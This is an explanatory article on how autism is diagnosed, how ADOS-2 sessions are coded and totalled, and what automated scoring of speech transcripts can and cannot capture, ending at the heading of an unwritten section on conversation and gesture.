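# Automated assessment of autism traits from language samples: what the ADOS-2 measures and how far machines can score it

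## How autism is diagnosed and why researchers want to score speech by machine

Autism, or autism spectrum disorder, is a neurodevelopmental condition that begins in early life and affects how a person communicates and interacts with others, as well as their interests, habits and reactions to sensation. Clinicians diagnose it from behaviour. One of their main instruments is the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, Second Edition (ADOS-2), in which a trained examiner talks and plays with a person for about an hour, following prescribed activities, then gives each behaviour on a list a numerical code. Several of those behaviours are ways of speaking, so researchers have recorded and transcribed ADOS-2 sessions and written programs that try to produce some of the codes, or an autism label, from the recordings (known as language samples) or the transcripts.

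Some programs score a single ADOS-2 item, such as how well a person keeps up a conversation. Some try to reproduce the ADOS-2 total, a sum of selected item codes that the examiner compares with a cutoff. Others classify people as autistic or not. A program that does one of these tasks well may not do the others well. For example, it could match examiners on the conversation item and still be poor at identifying who is autistic. Even a correct ADOS-2 total above the cutoff is not a diagnosis.

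### The diagnostic criteria

Two manuals define autism for clinical purposes. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose current version, DSM-5-TR, dates from 2022. The World Health Organization publishes the *International Classification of Diseases*, now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11).

To diagnose autism under the DSM, a clinician must find persistent deficits in each of three areas of social communication, which the CDC, the US public health agency, lists as social-emotional reciprocity (the give and take of conversation and shared feeling), nonverbal communication such as eye contact and gesture, and developing and maintaining relationships. The person must also show at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour: repetitive movements, speech or use of objects; insistence on sameness; unusually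 narrow or intense interests; and unusual reactions to sounds, textures, pain and other sensations. The signs must go back to early development, though they may become noticeable only when social demands exceed the person's ability to meet them. They must also cause significant impairment and not be better explained by intellectual disability or global developmental delay.

DSM-5-TR also clarified that a diagnosis requires deficits in all three social areas. The 2013 text introduced them with "as manifested by the following", which could be read as requiring only one or two. The revised wording, set out in *Autism diagnostic criteria* by the US charity Autism Speaks, is "as manifested by all of the following".

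ICD-11 covers the same two domains but sets no minimum number of features, so it leaves more to the clinician's judgment. The clinician separately records whether the person has a disorder of intellectual development and how impaired their functional language is.

Speech appears mainly in two of these criteria. The DSM lists failure of ordinary back-and-forth conversation as an example of a deficit in reciprocity, and echolalia (repeating other people's words) and idiosyncratic phrases as examples of repetitive behaviour. The other five features concern gesture and gaze, friendships, routines, interests and the senses. A person may talk about any of these, and an intense interest may well take over a conversation, but a language sample is at best indirect evidence of them. The DSM also has a separate diagnosis, social (pragmatic) communication disorder, for people who have marked deficits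 in social communication but do not otherwise meet the criteria for autism, so two people could produce very similar transcripts and rightly receive different diagnoses.

"Deficit" and "disorder" are the manuals' terms. According to Westby and Coburn-Pierce in *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Primary Care*, many autistic people prefer identity-first language ("autistic person" rather than "person with autism"), which clinicians are less likely to use.

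### What a full assessment contains

Clinicians diagnose autism from history, observation and judgement. No blood test, brain scan or genetic test can establish whether someone is autistic. In *Autism spectrum disorder in under 19s* (2011), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, tells clinicians not to carry out medical investigations routinely. It reserves genetic tests for children with particular physical features, congenital anomalies or signs of intellectual disability, and electroencephalography for suspected epilepsy. These tests are used to look for associated conditions.

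NICE specifies what every autism assessment of a child or young person must include. The team asks in detail about the parents' concerns and, where appropriate, the child's, and about life at home and at school. It takes a developmental history, observes and interacts with the child, takes a medical history and does a physical examination. It then considers other possible explanations for the signs, checks for conditions that often accompany autism, and draws up a profile of strengths and needs to guide support. The core team consists of a paediatrician or child psychiatrist, a speech and language therapist, and a psychologist. The ADOS-2 covers only the direct observation. It is usually paired with the Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised, a structured parent interview that covers the developmental history and takes 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

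The clinic observation and the reported signs can differ. For example, a child may manage an hour with one attentive adult in a quiet room but struggle every day in a noisy classroom. In such cases, NICE suggests gathering information from other sources or observing the child elsewhere, such as at school or at home. Older children may also have learned to hide their difficulties, and clinicians may miss autism in girls.

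Both NICE in the UK and the CDC in the US advise against basing an autism diagnosis on a single tool. NICE tells clinicians to combine all sources of information with clinical judgement and says, "Do not rely on any autism-specific diagnostic tool alone to diagnose autism." It last updated its guideline in 2017 and plans to review it only if new evidence is likely to change the recommendations. The CDC describes parents' accounts and professional observation as the two main sources of information. The advice against relying on one tool applies even when an expert administers the ADOS-2, so it would also apply to a program that reproduced the ADOS-2 without error.

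The rule has a practical reason. NICE's list of alternative explanations includes language disorder, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), anxiety, psychosis, hearing impairment and selective mutism, each of which can alter how a person talks in an interview. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026) notes that social difficulties and similar traits occur to varying degrees across the whole population, and that a diagnosis depends on how severe and persistent they are and how much they affect a person's functioning. The reviewers warn that an inaccurate diagnosis can direct someone towards the wrong treatment and obscure other conditions. A language sample shows some traits at one moment, but it contains little evidence of whether they persist and almost none of how the person copes at work or school.

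### Grammar, pragmatics and prosody

Autism affects some aspects of speech more than others. One aspect is structural language, which covers vocabulary and grammar, including how a speaker inflects and orders words. A child who says "he goed home" has made a structural error, though any listener will understand.

Pragmatic language is the use of language in social context, which includes taking turns, staying on topic and giving listeners the information they need to follow. If someone begins a story with "She gave it back to him in the end", the sentence is grammatical, but the listener can't tell who the people are or what was given back.

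Prosody is the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech. Stressing "your" in "I didn't take your coat" hints that the speaker took somebody else's, which the same words don't do when spoken at a level pitch.

Many autistic people speak fluently and grammatically. Language impairment is not part of the DSM's definition of autism, and clinicians note separately whether it is present. NICE cautions that clinicians may miss autism in verbally able children and should not rule it out because a child met normal language milestones. A fluent autistic adult's speech may be unusual in its word choice. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Multi-Agent Dialogue Framework for Assessing Social Language Disorder Traits*, give the example of a speaker who describes people entering a building "through various apertures". A grammar checker would find no error in that phrase, and a count of rare words would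 score it highly. Conversely, a child who has a language disorder but is not autistic may make many grammatical errors. A program that relies on structural features can therefore detect language disorder when its designers believe it detects autism.

### The case for automation

The most common argument for scoring speech by machine is the length of the queue for diagnosis. In May 2026, 310,794 patients in England had an open referral for suspected autism, according to NHS Digital's *Autism Statistics, July 2025 to June 2026* (2026). The June figure was lower, at 294,792, but only because the Owl Centre, a large provider that accounted for 22,900 patients in May, missed the deadline for submitting its data. Without the Owl Centre's patients, the count rose by nearly 7,000 from May to June.

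NICE recommends that an autism assessment start within three months of referral, but most patients wait longer. NHS Digital counted 270,701 patients with open referrals in March 2026, and 89.7% of these referrals had been open for at least 13 weeks. Only 3.7% of the patients who had waited that long had had a first appointment in time. Services closed 13,153 referrals that month, and at that pace the current list would take more than twenty months to clear. The National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times November 2025* (2025) reports an average wait of over 16 months in September 2025 and waits of up to three years in some areas.

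NHS Digital measures the wait from referral to the first appointment the patient attends, or to the end of the month if there has been none, so the wait for a diagnosis is longer. The backlog is plainly very large, but changes in reporting make its rate of growth less certain. The National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times* (2026) gives a 15% rise in open referrals in the year to June 2026, but it leaves the Owl Centre out of the June count, which makes the rise smaller. In the other direction, a provider called HealthHarmonie began to report suspected-autism referrals only in April 2026 and accounted for 2,860 of the 17,509 new ones in June.

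Hu and colleagues cite earlier US surveys in which nearly two-thirds of speciality centres reported waits of more than four months for an evaluation, and more than one in five had waiting lists of over a year or had stopped taking referrals. Families in rural areas, on low incomes or from minority communities faced greater barriers. The average time from a parent's first concern to a confirmed diagnosis exceeded 27 months, which Hu and colleagues attribute mainly to a shortage of trained evaluators and the length of assessments. They also cite a randomised trial in which children who began intervention at 18 months of age gained more in language and everyday skills than children who began at 27 months. That trial supports diagnosing toddlers sooner more strongly than it supports scoring transcripts, because most children of that age do not yet speak in the sentences that transcript-scoring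 programs need.

In surveys that Hu and colleagues cite, 77% of clinics named the length of assessments and the burden of documentation as primary barriers. Module 4 of the ADOS-2, the version for verbally fluent older adolescents and adults, takes 45 to 90 minutes to administer, and the examiner then has to code and write up the session. A program that scores the recording would save the examiner some of the coding and writing, but the examiner would still have to conduct the interview unless the program did that too. Hu and colleagues have built a system meant to conduct the interview, in which one language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) picks questions likely to bring out unusual language, and have tested it on simulated patients.

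Researchers face a workload problem too. Before a study can relate speech to anything else, someone has to transcribe the recordings and mark the features of interest, which takes far longer than the conversations did. Hu and colleagues had trained clinical annotators check 484 stretches of dialogue for ten kinds of unusual language, a total of 4,840 separate decisions. The dialogue all came from 44 interviews with 35 people. Few teams can do the same for thousands of speakers, which is one reason studies in this field are small.

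Therapists and trial researchers also want to know whether a person's communication has changed over several months, and the ADOS-2 is poorly suited to this. Each item has only a few possible scores, so a modest improvement can leave them all unchanged. An examiner who knows that the person has been in therapy may also score more generously. A program could apply the same rule to every recording and give a finer-grained score, and each repeat would cost little.

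The National Autistic Society, which campaigns for more funding, blames delays in autism assessment on a lack of investment and points out that the health service has no workforce plan for these assessments. The Department of Health and Social Care review calls for support based on need before, during and after assessment, so that people would not have to wait for a diagnosis to get help. Neither remedy involves software. Faster coding would shorten one step in an assessment that also includes a developmental history, a physical examination and a discussion of the findings with the family. Its effect on waiting times depends on how much time that step takes in a given clinic.

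### Five proposed uses

Researchers have proposed such programs for five jobs, which differ in who is tested and in what happens after a mistake.

Screening looks for possible autism in people who have not yet been referred. Hu and colleagues mean this use when they write of "scalable AI-assisted clinical screening". A false alarm worries a family and adds a needless referral to the queue, while a missed case may delay recognition by years. NICE allows structured tools to be used to gather information at this stage but does not consider them essential, and it warns that a negative score does not rule out autism.

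Triage comes after referral, when a score would help a team decide whom to see first, or who needs the full assessment and who a shorter one. Everyone on the list has already shown some sign that prompted concern, so the program has to distinguish autism from ADHD, anxiety or language disorder, which is much harder than distinguishing it from typical development. Errors put fluent speakers with subtle signs at most risk, because a low score could move them to the back of a queue that is already more than a year long.

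A more modest proposal is to use a program to help examiners code items. The examiner conducts the session as usual, and the program suggests a code for one behaviour, perhaps with supporting passages from the transcript. The examiner can accept or overrule the suggestion. The natural test is whether the program's codes match those of trained examiners about as closely as the examiners' codes match one another. Even a program that passed could do harm if busy examiners stopped checking its suggestions.

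Measuring change requires at least two recordings of the same person. The score must stay stable when the person has not changed, even if the topic or the examiner's manner differs, and must shift when the person has changed. A score's ability to distinguish autistic from non-autistic speakers does little to ensure this. Suitable data are scarce. In the collection that Hu and colleagues used, only nine of the 35 participants had a second interview, about six months after the first.

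The last use is diagnosis, in which the program would decide whether a person is autistic. The guidelines rule this out for any single instrument. A language sample contains no early history or medical examination, and it offers little basis for weighing other explanations. Many papers still report how often a program's label matches a diagnosis. That figure is a useful measure of how well speech separates the groups in one study, but it does not show that the program can do a clinician's job.

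### How to read the accuracy figures

Accuracy studies compare a program's output with a reference standard, which is the judgement the researchers treat as correct. This is usually a clinician's diagnosis or an examiner's item code. In the following invented example, clinicians have fully assessed 200 people, and a program has either flagged each person as autistic or cleared them, based on their recordings.

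| | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Cleared | 10 | 135 | 145 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of autistic people whom the test flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-autistic people whom the test clears, here 135 of 150, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are autistic, here 40 of 55, or 73%. It would fall if a smaller share of the people tested were autistic. Positive predictive value matters most to someone who has just been flagged, because it is the probability that the flag is correct.

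A study can produce all of these numbers only if it includes people with and without the condition. All 35 participants in the data that Hu and colleagues used had an autism diagnosis. Results from that group can show how much of autistic speakers' unusual language a system detects, but not how often it would wrongly flag people without autism.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the program gets right, is easy to misread. In the table it is 87.5% (175 of 200), but a program that labeled everyone as not autistic would still score 75%, because three-quarters of the group are not autistic.

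Item codes raise the same difficulty, and researchers deal with it by correcting for chance. The usual statistic is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of cases on which two raters would match if each assigned codes at random, but at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters each code a behaviour as absent in nine people out of ten, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 88% gives a kappa of only 0.33. For the program and the clinicians in the table, chance agreement is about 61%, so almost the same raw agreement, 87.5%, gives a kappa of 0.68.

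Many ADOS-2 items have ordered codes, where 0 means no sign of unusual behaviour and higher numbers mean clearer signs. For these items, researchers often measure agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If an examiner gives a 2, a program is penalised more for returning a 0 than for returning a 1.

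## How an ADOS-2 session becomes a score

The rules for turning an ADOS-2 session into a total score, and that score into a category such as "autism spectrum", have changed several times since 1989. Published studies still mix versions of these rules.

### From the 1989 schedule to the second edition

*Autism diagnostic observation schedule* (1989) describes a standard series of activities that give a person reasons to interact, with codes for particular behaviours and general ratings of their quality. The developers tried the schedule on autistic and non-autistic children and adolescents aged 6 to 18, who had either mild intellectual disability or average intelligence. They also wrote an algorithm, a fixed rule for combining item codes, which translated the draft ICD-10 guidelines for autism into abnormal codes on specified items.

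*The autism diagnostic observation schedule-generic* (2000) presents four modules of about 30 minutes each, because one set of activities could not suit both a child with no speech and a talkative adult. The examiner picks one module according to the person's expressive language (the language they produce rather than understand). The developers tested the modules on 223 children and adults and set one threshold for autism and a lower one for the broader autism spectrum.

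Under the 2000 rules, a person had to reach separate cutoffs for communication, social behaviour and the two combined. *Testing the accuracy of an observation-based classifier for rapid detection of autism* lists the Module 1 autism cutoffs as 4, 7 and 12. A child who scored 3 for communication and 10 for social behaviour would have a total of 13 but miss the autism classification because the communication score was one point too low. Examiners also coded repetitive behaviours, but these codes did not affect the classification.

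*A Replication of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS) Revised Algorithms* (Gotham, Risi and colleagues, 2008) tested new scoring rules, which members of the team had proposed the year before, on 1,282 assessments of children from 11 North American sites. The new rules merged the social and communication items into one group, because earlier studies had found that a single factor best described them. Repetitive behaviours now counted towards the total, the cutoffs applied to that single total, and every algorithm for children had 14 items. The second edition adopted these rules for Modules 1 to 3 in 2012 and added a Toddler Module. Catherine Lord and Susan Risi, who helped develop and revise the instrument, receive royalties from its sales.

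### Why speech decides the module

The Toddler Module is for children up to 30 months old. Module 1 is for older children who do not consistently speak in phrases, and Module 2 is for people who use phrases but are not yet fluent. Fluent children and younger adolescents take Module 3, and fluent older adolescents and adults take Module 4.

The ADOS-2 manual's standard for "fluent" speech is roughly the language of a typical four-year-old, who uses a range of sentence types and links ideas with words like "but" or "though" (Dale, Sakkalou and colleagues, 2024, *Modification and Validation of an Autism Observational Assessment Including ADOS-2*). *Creating a diagnostic assessment model for autism spectrum disorder* adds that the speaker should be able to describe events beyond the immediate setting but may still make some grammatical errors.

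The examiner considers language first because it limits what an activity can reveal. A child who speaks only twenty single words would fail if asked to tell the story in a picture book, and the examiner would not know whether the cause was autism or a small vocabulary. An absence of social behaviour is more informative when the activities are within the child's ability.

The match is imperfect, and a change of module can look like a change in the person. Gotham, Pickles and Lord (2008), in *Standardizing ADOS Scores for a Measure of Severity in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, warn that moving up to Module 3 may inflate a child's severity score. Hus and Lord (2014), in *The Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, Module 4*, describe a girl they call Emily, whose scores improved in early childhood as she began to point at things and show them to people. At 11 she had enough language for Module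 3, and her scores worsened. Hus and Lord suggest that she may have appeared to decline because she now had enough speech to repeat herself and dwell on unusual topics.

The examiner chooses between Modules 3 and 4 based on the person's age and whether the materials suit them. *Effects of Delay, Question Type, and Socioemotional Support on Episodic Memory Retrieval* (Almeida, Lamb and Weisblatt, 2018), a study of children's memory, reports that clinicians gave Module 4 to seven of 27 autistic participants aged 6 to 15.

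### Inside a session

Almeida and colleagues recorded the contents of the ADOS-2 session in detail because the children later had to recall it. The sessions followed a fixed sequence and lasted 40 to 53 minutes, depending on how long each child took.

The developers call the activities "presses". A press makes a behaviour natural without asking for it. For example, an examiner might mention a weekend trip and then pause. Many people would ask where she went. If she said, "Ask me about my trip", she would learn only whether the person can follow an instruction.

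Module 3 opens with a construction task, in which the child arranges blocks to match a printed design. The examiner can hold some blocks back to give the child a reason to ask for more. The child then plays alone with action figures, a toy dinosaur, miniature food and a few pieces of junk. The examiner later joins in and can see whether the child takes up a new idea, offers her a figure or keeps playing without responding to her.

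In the demonstration task, the examiner traces an imaginary sink and toothbrush on the table and asks the child to show and explain how to brush teeth. There is no real brush, so the child has to mime.

Several activities draw out longer stretches of speech. The child describes a detailed picture and tells the story in a picture book. *Social language in autism spectrum disorder* reports that one such book is David Wiesner's *Tuesday*, in which frogs float into a town on lily pads. The characters are surprised, so the child has a chance to mention what someone thinks or feels, but the examiner's introduction does not ask for it. The child also tells a story from a set of cartoon cards and then tells it again without them. With no cards to point at or look down at, the child has more opportunity to gesture and make eye contact during the second telling.

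Conversation is a separate activity but can happen at any time. The examiner usually picks up on something the child has said, perhaps about a video game or a holiday, and invites the child to say more. *Evidence of embodied social competence during conversation in high functioning children* lists what examiners look for, including whether the child elaborates, builds on what was said and helps to keep the conversation going. The examiner also asks about emotions and relationships. Near the end, the child makes up a story using a few unrelated objects, such as a piece of string and a paper umbrella.

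The session also includes a break, which is part of the observation. In their replication study, Gotham and colleagues call an unhurried pace and some less structured time between tasks crucial for seeing repetitive behaviours. A child who is busy with one task after another has little opportunity to flap their hands or examine the texture of a toy.

Module 4 leaves out the play with action figures and keeps most of the other activities. *Predictive model using autism diagnostic observation schedule, second edition for differential diagnosis* counts 15 activities and 32 coded items in Module 4, compared with 14 activities and 29 items in Module 3.

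Examiners may change the order of the tasks and talk with the person to keep up rapport. If a child does not know how to begin a story, the examiner may describe the first picture as an example. Part of the story in the language sample is then the examiner's. *Linguistic markers of autism in girls* excluded recordings in which the clinician had taken an active part in the narration.

A session with larger changes is no longer a standard ADOS-2. For children with visual impairment, Dale and colleagues removed every picture task, let the children explore toys by touch, and dropped three items that depend on sight, including eye contact. They had to validate the modified version separately because the standard cutoffs apply only to the standard activities and items.

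### From codes to a total

After the session, the examiner codes every item, drawing on notes and on everything the person did, not just one activity. *Subdimensions of social‐communication behavior in autism* gives the general meaning of the codes:

- 0: no sign of the abnormality that the item describes
- 1: mildly abnormal or slightly unusual behaviour
- 2: definitely abnormal behaviour of the kind described
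- 3: behaviour so marked that it interferes with the session, or so limited that the examiner cannot judge its quality

Examiners use additional codes, such as 7 and 8, when the behaviour is abnormal in some other way or does not occur. These codes add nothing to the total. Some items also skip a value. For example, examiners can score the "unusual eye contact" item only as 0 or 2.

The examiner then converts every 3 to a 2, which limits the influence of any one item, and selects the items used in the algorithm. In Module 3, these are 14 of the 29 items. The other 15 may help the clinician describe the child but do not count towards the classification.

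Ten of the selected items make up the Social Affect score, which ranges from 0 to 20. The other four make up the Restricted and Repetitive Behaviour score, which ranges from 0 to 8:

algorithm total = Social Affect + Restricted and Repetitive Behaviour

The examiner compares this total with two cutoffs. A total below the lower cutoff is classified as "nonspectrum", a total at or above the higher cutoff as "autism", and any total in between, including one equal to the lower cutoff, as "autism spectrum". The cutoffs below come from the conversion table that Gotham, Pickles and Lord published for Modules 1 to 3.

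| Algorithm | Autism spectrum | Autism |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1, few or no words | 11 | 16 |
| Module 1, some words | 8 | 12 |
| Module 2, under 5 years | 7 | 10 |
| Module 2, 5 years and over | 8 | 9 |
| Module 3 | 7 | 9 |

### A worked case

In this invented case, an eight-year-old boy takes Module 3. He is friendly and tells the stories well, but he brings up lifts so often that the examiner has to cut one activity short.

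| Item | Code | Points counted |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual eye contact | 0 | 0 |
| Amount of reciprocal social communication | 1 | 1 |
| Facial expressions directed to the examiner | 1 | 1 |
| Quality of rapport | 0 | 0 |
| Shared enjoyment | 0 | 0 |
| Quality of social overtures | 1 | 1 |
| Conversation (A8) | 1 | 1 |
| Descriptive gestures | 0 | 0 |
| Quality of social response | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting of events | 0 | 0 |
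| **Social Affect** | | **4** |
| Stereotyped or idiosyncratic language (A4) | 0 | 0 |
| Unusual sensory interest | 0 | 0 |
| Highly specific topics | 3 | 2 |
| Hand mannerisms | 0 | 0 |
| **Restricted and Repetitive Behaviour** | | **2** |
| **Algorithm total** | | **6** |

His total of 6 is one point below the lower cutoff, so his classification is nonspectrum. If the examiner had forgotten to convert the 3 to a 2, the total would have been 7 and the classification would have been wrong.

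Now suppose a second examiner watches the recording and gives conversation a 2 instead of a 1, because the boy so often steered the talk back to lifts. Social Affect rises to 5 and the total to 7, so the classification becomes autism spectrum even though the boy's behaviour is the same.

The effect of a disagreement depends on the item, the codes involved and the child's total. Eye contact has no code of 1, so a different judgement on that item would raise the boy's total from 6 to 8. A disagreement between 2 and 3 on any item would not change the total. For a child with a total of 14, a one-point disagreement on conversation would not affect the classification. A program that scores every item within one point of the examiner may therefore look accurate and still misclassify children near a cutoff.

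### The comparison score

A total of 10 means different things in different modules. It puts a fluent eight-year-old in the autism range but leaves a three-year-old with no words below the lower cutoff. Children with less language tend to have higher totals, so a drop in a child's total may partly reflect growing language. The comparison score, which research papers usually call the calibrated severity score, is meant to correct for this.

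Gotham, Pickles and Lord developed the calibrated severity score from 1,807 assessments of 1,118 autistic children and adolescents, whom they divided into 18 groups by age and language level. Within each group, they converted raw totals in the nonspectrum range to scores of 1 to 3, those in the autism spectrum range to 4 or 5, and those in the autism range to 6 through 10. They set the boundaries inside each range by percentiles, so each score from 6 to 10 covers roughly a fifth of the assessments in the autism range. Verbal IQ explained 43% of the variation in raw totals but only 10% of the variation in calibrated scores.

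For a fluent child aged six to nine, a total of 5 or 6 converts to a comparison score of 3, a total of 7 to a 4, a total of 8 to a 5, and a total of 9 or 10 to a 6. Totals of 18 or more convert to a 10. The boy in the worked case therefore has a 3 from the first examiner and a 4 from the second. *Assessing Autism Co-Occurrence in Fragile X Syndrome* (Chavers Edgar, Elmquist and colleagues, 2025) describes scores of 1 and 2 as minimal or no evidence of autistic traits, 3 and 4 as low evidence, and 5 to 7 as moderate. Both of the boy's scores are in the low range, although the two examiners' classifications differ.

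The comparison score describes the strength of autistic behaviour in one session, relative to other autistic people of similar age and language level. It does not measure how much help a person needs, so two children who score 7 may lead very different lives. The score is also imprecise. For Module 4, Hus and Lord give a 95% confidence interval of about two points either side of the score, so a one-point change between two sessions is weak evidence that the person has changed.

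### Why Module 4 has a later algorithm

The researchers who revised the children's algorithms left Module 4 out because they thought older adolescents and adults needed a separate study. The second edition, published in 2012, therefore kept the old Module 4 algorithm, which had separate cutoffs for communication and social behaviour. Module 4 also had no comparison score, so researchers could not readily compare an adult's result with that person's childhood results.

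Hus and Lord filled the gap with 437 assessments of 393 people, which 54 examiners had carried out over 18 years. They kept a social or communication item if no more than 20% of people with an autism diagnosis scored 0 on it and no more than 20% of non-autistic people scored 2 or 3. They also kept four items that just missed one of these limits but matched items in the other modules. They rejected an item on responsibility because too many non-autistic people scored 1 or 2 on it.

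The revised algorithm has 15 items, ten for Social Affect and five for Restricted and Repetitive Behaviour. Like the Module 3 algorithm, it includes conversation and stereotyped language, but it replaces reporting of events with an item on insight, and its additional repetitive-behaviour item covers abnormalities of speech such as unusual intonation. It has one main cutoff, at 8, because DSM-5 had by then merged autism and its related diagnoses into a single disorder. Hus and Lord suggest a cutoff of 10 for researchers who want fewer false positives and will accept more missed cases.

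A total of 7 counts as autism spectrum in Module 3 but as nonspectrum under the revised Module 4 algorithm. Because studies of adults may use either the old or the revised algorithm, the same item codes can lead to different classifications in two papers. The conversion table for comparison scores stops at age 39 because only nine of the autistic participants were older.

### Classification and diagnosis

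The total score determines the ADOS-2 classification, which does not follow the diagnostic criteria exactly. The DSM requires both social difficulties and repetitive behaviours, while the algorithm requires only a high enough total. In Module 3, for example, a child with 7 points for Social Affect and none for repetitive behaviour is classified as autism spectrum.

Hus and Lord tested a stricter rule for Module 4, under which a person also had to score at least one point for repetitive behaviour. The rule correctly identified 96.7% of non-autistic participants but only 75.5% of autistic ones. They did not adopt it, because some autistic people show little or no repetitive behaviour in 40 minutes with an examiner. A clinician can look for evidence of such behaviour elsewhere, such as in a parent's account of the child's routines.

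Clinicians can overrule the classification in either direction. Gotham, Pickles and Lord point out that a child without autism may have a comparison score of 6 while an autistic child has a 3, if the first child happened to show more autistic behaviour in the session. They describe a boy they call Daniel, whom clinicians judged not to be autistic when they first assessed him at 34 months. A year later they diagnosed pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified, which DSM-5 has since merged into autism spectrum disorder, and the diagnosis remained stable. Daniel's comparison score was never higher than 3, which is in the nonspectrum range, over four assessments up to the age of ten.

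In the replication study by Gotham and colleagues, six children under the age of five had the same diagnosis as Daniel but fell short of the new cutoff. Five of them came from one research site, and each missed it by one point. Their ADOS scores for repetitive behaviour were low, although their parents had reported about as much of it as parents of similar children in the earlier study. The researchers suspected that examiners at that site had observed or coded repetitive behaviour differently, perhaps because it had not counted towards the total under the old rules.

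## What the ADOS-2 measures in language and what a transcript leaves out

In Modules 3 and 4 of the ADOS-2, the versions for fluent speakers, the letter in an item's code shows its subject: A for language and communication, B for social interaction, and D for repetitive behaviour and narrow interests. The numbering differs between modules. For example, B9 is the quality of a person's social responses in Module 3 and the quality of their social overtures in Module 4. The numbers below are from Module 3 unless stated otherwise.

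A1, which rates overall level of language, is of little use for telling fluent speakers apart. *Autism symptoms in anorexia nervosa* compared 151 female participants who had anorexia, had recovered from it or were autistic, and none scored above 0 on A1. The other language items varied widely in how well they separated these groups.

### Pitch, rate and rhythm

The speech abnormalities item (A2) covers how a person sounds. *Speech pattern disorders in verbally fluent individuals with autism spectrum disorder* (Hu, Thrasher and colleagues, 2025) gives the Module 4 codes. An examiner gives a 0 for speech with varied intonation, reasonable volume and a regular rhythm. The examiner gives a 1 if intonation is rather flat or exaggerated, or if speech is slightly too loud or quiet, or somewhat slow, fast or jerky. A 2 requires only one clear abnormality, such as a toneless, mechanical voice or a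 rhythm so irregular that the listener misses words.

Stammering has its own code, 7, unless the person also has odd intonation, in which case the examiner gives a 1 or a 2.

A plain transcript contains almost none of this evidence, since "I went to the shop" looks the same whether the speaker was lively or monotonous. The loss matters more for adults, because A2 counts towards the revised Module 4 total but not the Module 3 total. In the anorexia study, 46% of autistic participants scored above 0 on A2, compared with 20% of those with anorexia and 13% of those who had recovered from it.

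### Repeated and unusual phrases

Immediate echolalia (A3) means repeating what the examiner has just said, such as answering "Do you have a pet?" with "Have a pet." People can also echo signs. In *Assessment of Autism Spectrum Disorder in Deaf Adults with Intellectual Disability*, examiners scored the exact repetition of their own signs. Echolalia is rare in fluent adults, and none of the autistic participants in the anorexia study scored above 0 for it. A program can easily find a repeated phrase in a transcript, but "A pet?" may be a request for confirmation, which a listener would recognise from the rising pitch.

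Item A4 covers stereotyped or idiosyncratic language, including phrases the person heard long ago and now reuses. The table paraphrases the codes in Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), *Exploiting large language models for diagnosing autism associated language disorders*. The right-hand column gives invented replies to "What did you do at the weekend?", each meant to be typical of how that child talked throughout the session.

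| Code | What the examiner has heard | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stereotyped or odd phrases rarely or never | "We went swimming and my brother lost his goggles." |
| 1 | Speech more repetitive or formal than that of others with similar language, but not obviously odd; or an occasional odd phrase amid plenty of flexible speech | "We proceeded to the swimming baths, where my brother mislaid his goggles." |
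| 2 | Stereotyped or odd phrases often, with some other spontaneous speech | "We did the splash house, terms and conditions apply. My brother lost his goggles, terms and conditions apply." |
| 3 | Odd or stereotyped speech almost all the time | "Terms and conditions apply. Splash house. Terms and conditions apply." |

The code is higher when a speaker uses odd phrases more often and flexible speech less often. Because the examiner compares the speaker with others at the same language level, a seven-year-old could get a 1 for wording that would be unremarkable in a law student.

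Hu and colleagues list ten kinds of unusual language, drawn from the knowledge of ADOS-2 examiners. Some are unusual word choices, such as "mideast" for "midwest", "you" for "I", or simple ideas phrased like a legal document. Others are remarks that don't fit the moment, such as a joke in a serious discussion, "oh, thank you" when there is nothing to be thankful for, or a cliché like "circle of life" in place of an answer. The list also includes echoing, empty tags such as "you know what I mean", social phrases repeated in an unchanging tone, and lines from films or advertisements delivered with the original intonation.

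The last two kinds depend on sound as well as words. A reader may also miss a line borrowed from a film they don't know. Conversely, they may mistake empty tags for a sign of autism, though many people who are not autistic use them constantly.

An A4 code above 0 is neither necessary for autism nor specific to it. All the participants in Hu and colleagues' data were autistic, but 13 of the 44 recordings had an A4 code of 0. In the anorexia study, 17% of autistic participants scored above 0, compared with 22% of those with anorexia.

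### Exchanging information and reporting events

Offering information (A5) measures whether people volunteer things about their own lives, thoughts or feelings, and asking for information (A6) measures whether they show interest in those of the examiner. When the examiner mentions a weekend trip and then pauses, the person has a chance to do either. Neither item counts towards the Module 3 total.

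Offering information and asking for it both leave clear traces in a transcript, but the anorexia study gives little reason to treat either as a strong sign of autism. About 30% of each group scored above 0 for offering information. For asking, 72% of participants with anorexia, 80% of those who had recovered and 85% of autistic participants scored above 0, perhaps because most people don't expect to ask a clinician about her weekend.

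Reporting of events (A7) does count. *Copiloting Diagnosis of Autism in Real Clinical Scenarios via LLMs* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the criteria for this and seven other Module 3 items. To score 0, the child must clearly describe a specific, real and out-of-the-ordinary event without needing to be asked for details. The examiner may open with a general question. For example, a girl would score 0 if the examiner said, "Tell me about your summer," and she answered, "We were on a ferry and the engine broke, so another boat towed us back and everybody got free chips."

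A well-ordered account of a routine, such as "After school I get the bus, then I have toast, then I feed the fish," gets a 1. If the girl says only that her summer was "fine", and the examiner has to ask where she went, how she travelled and what went wrong, the code is 2. A story that is unlikely to be true also gets a 2. The examiner gives a 3 when even specific questions get inconsistent or insufficient answers.

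A transcript preserves most of the evidence for A7 (Reporting of Events), including how much prompting the child needed and whether the events follow in order. It cannot show whether the events really happened, but the examiner may not know that either.

### Conversation and gesture

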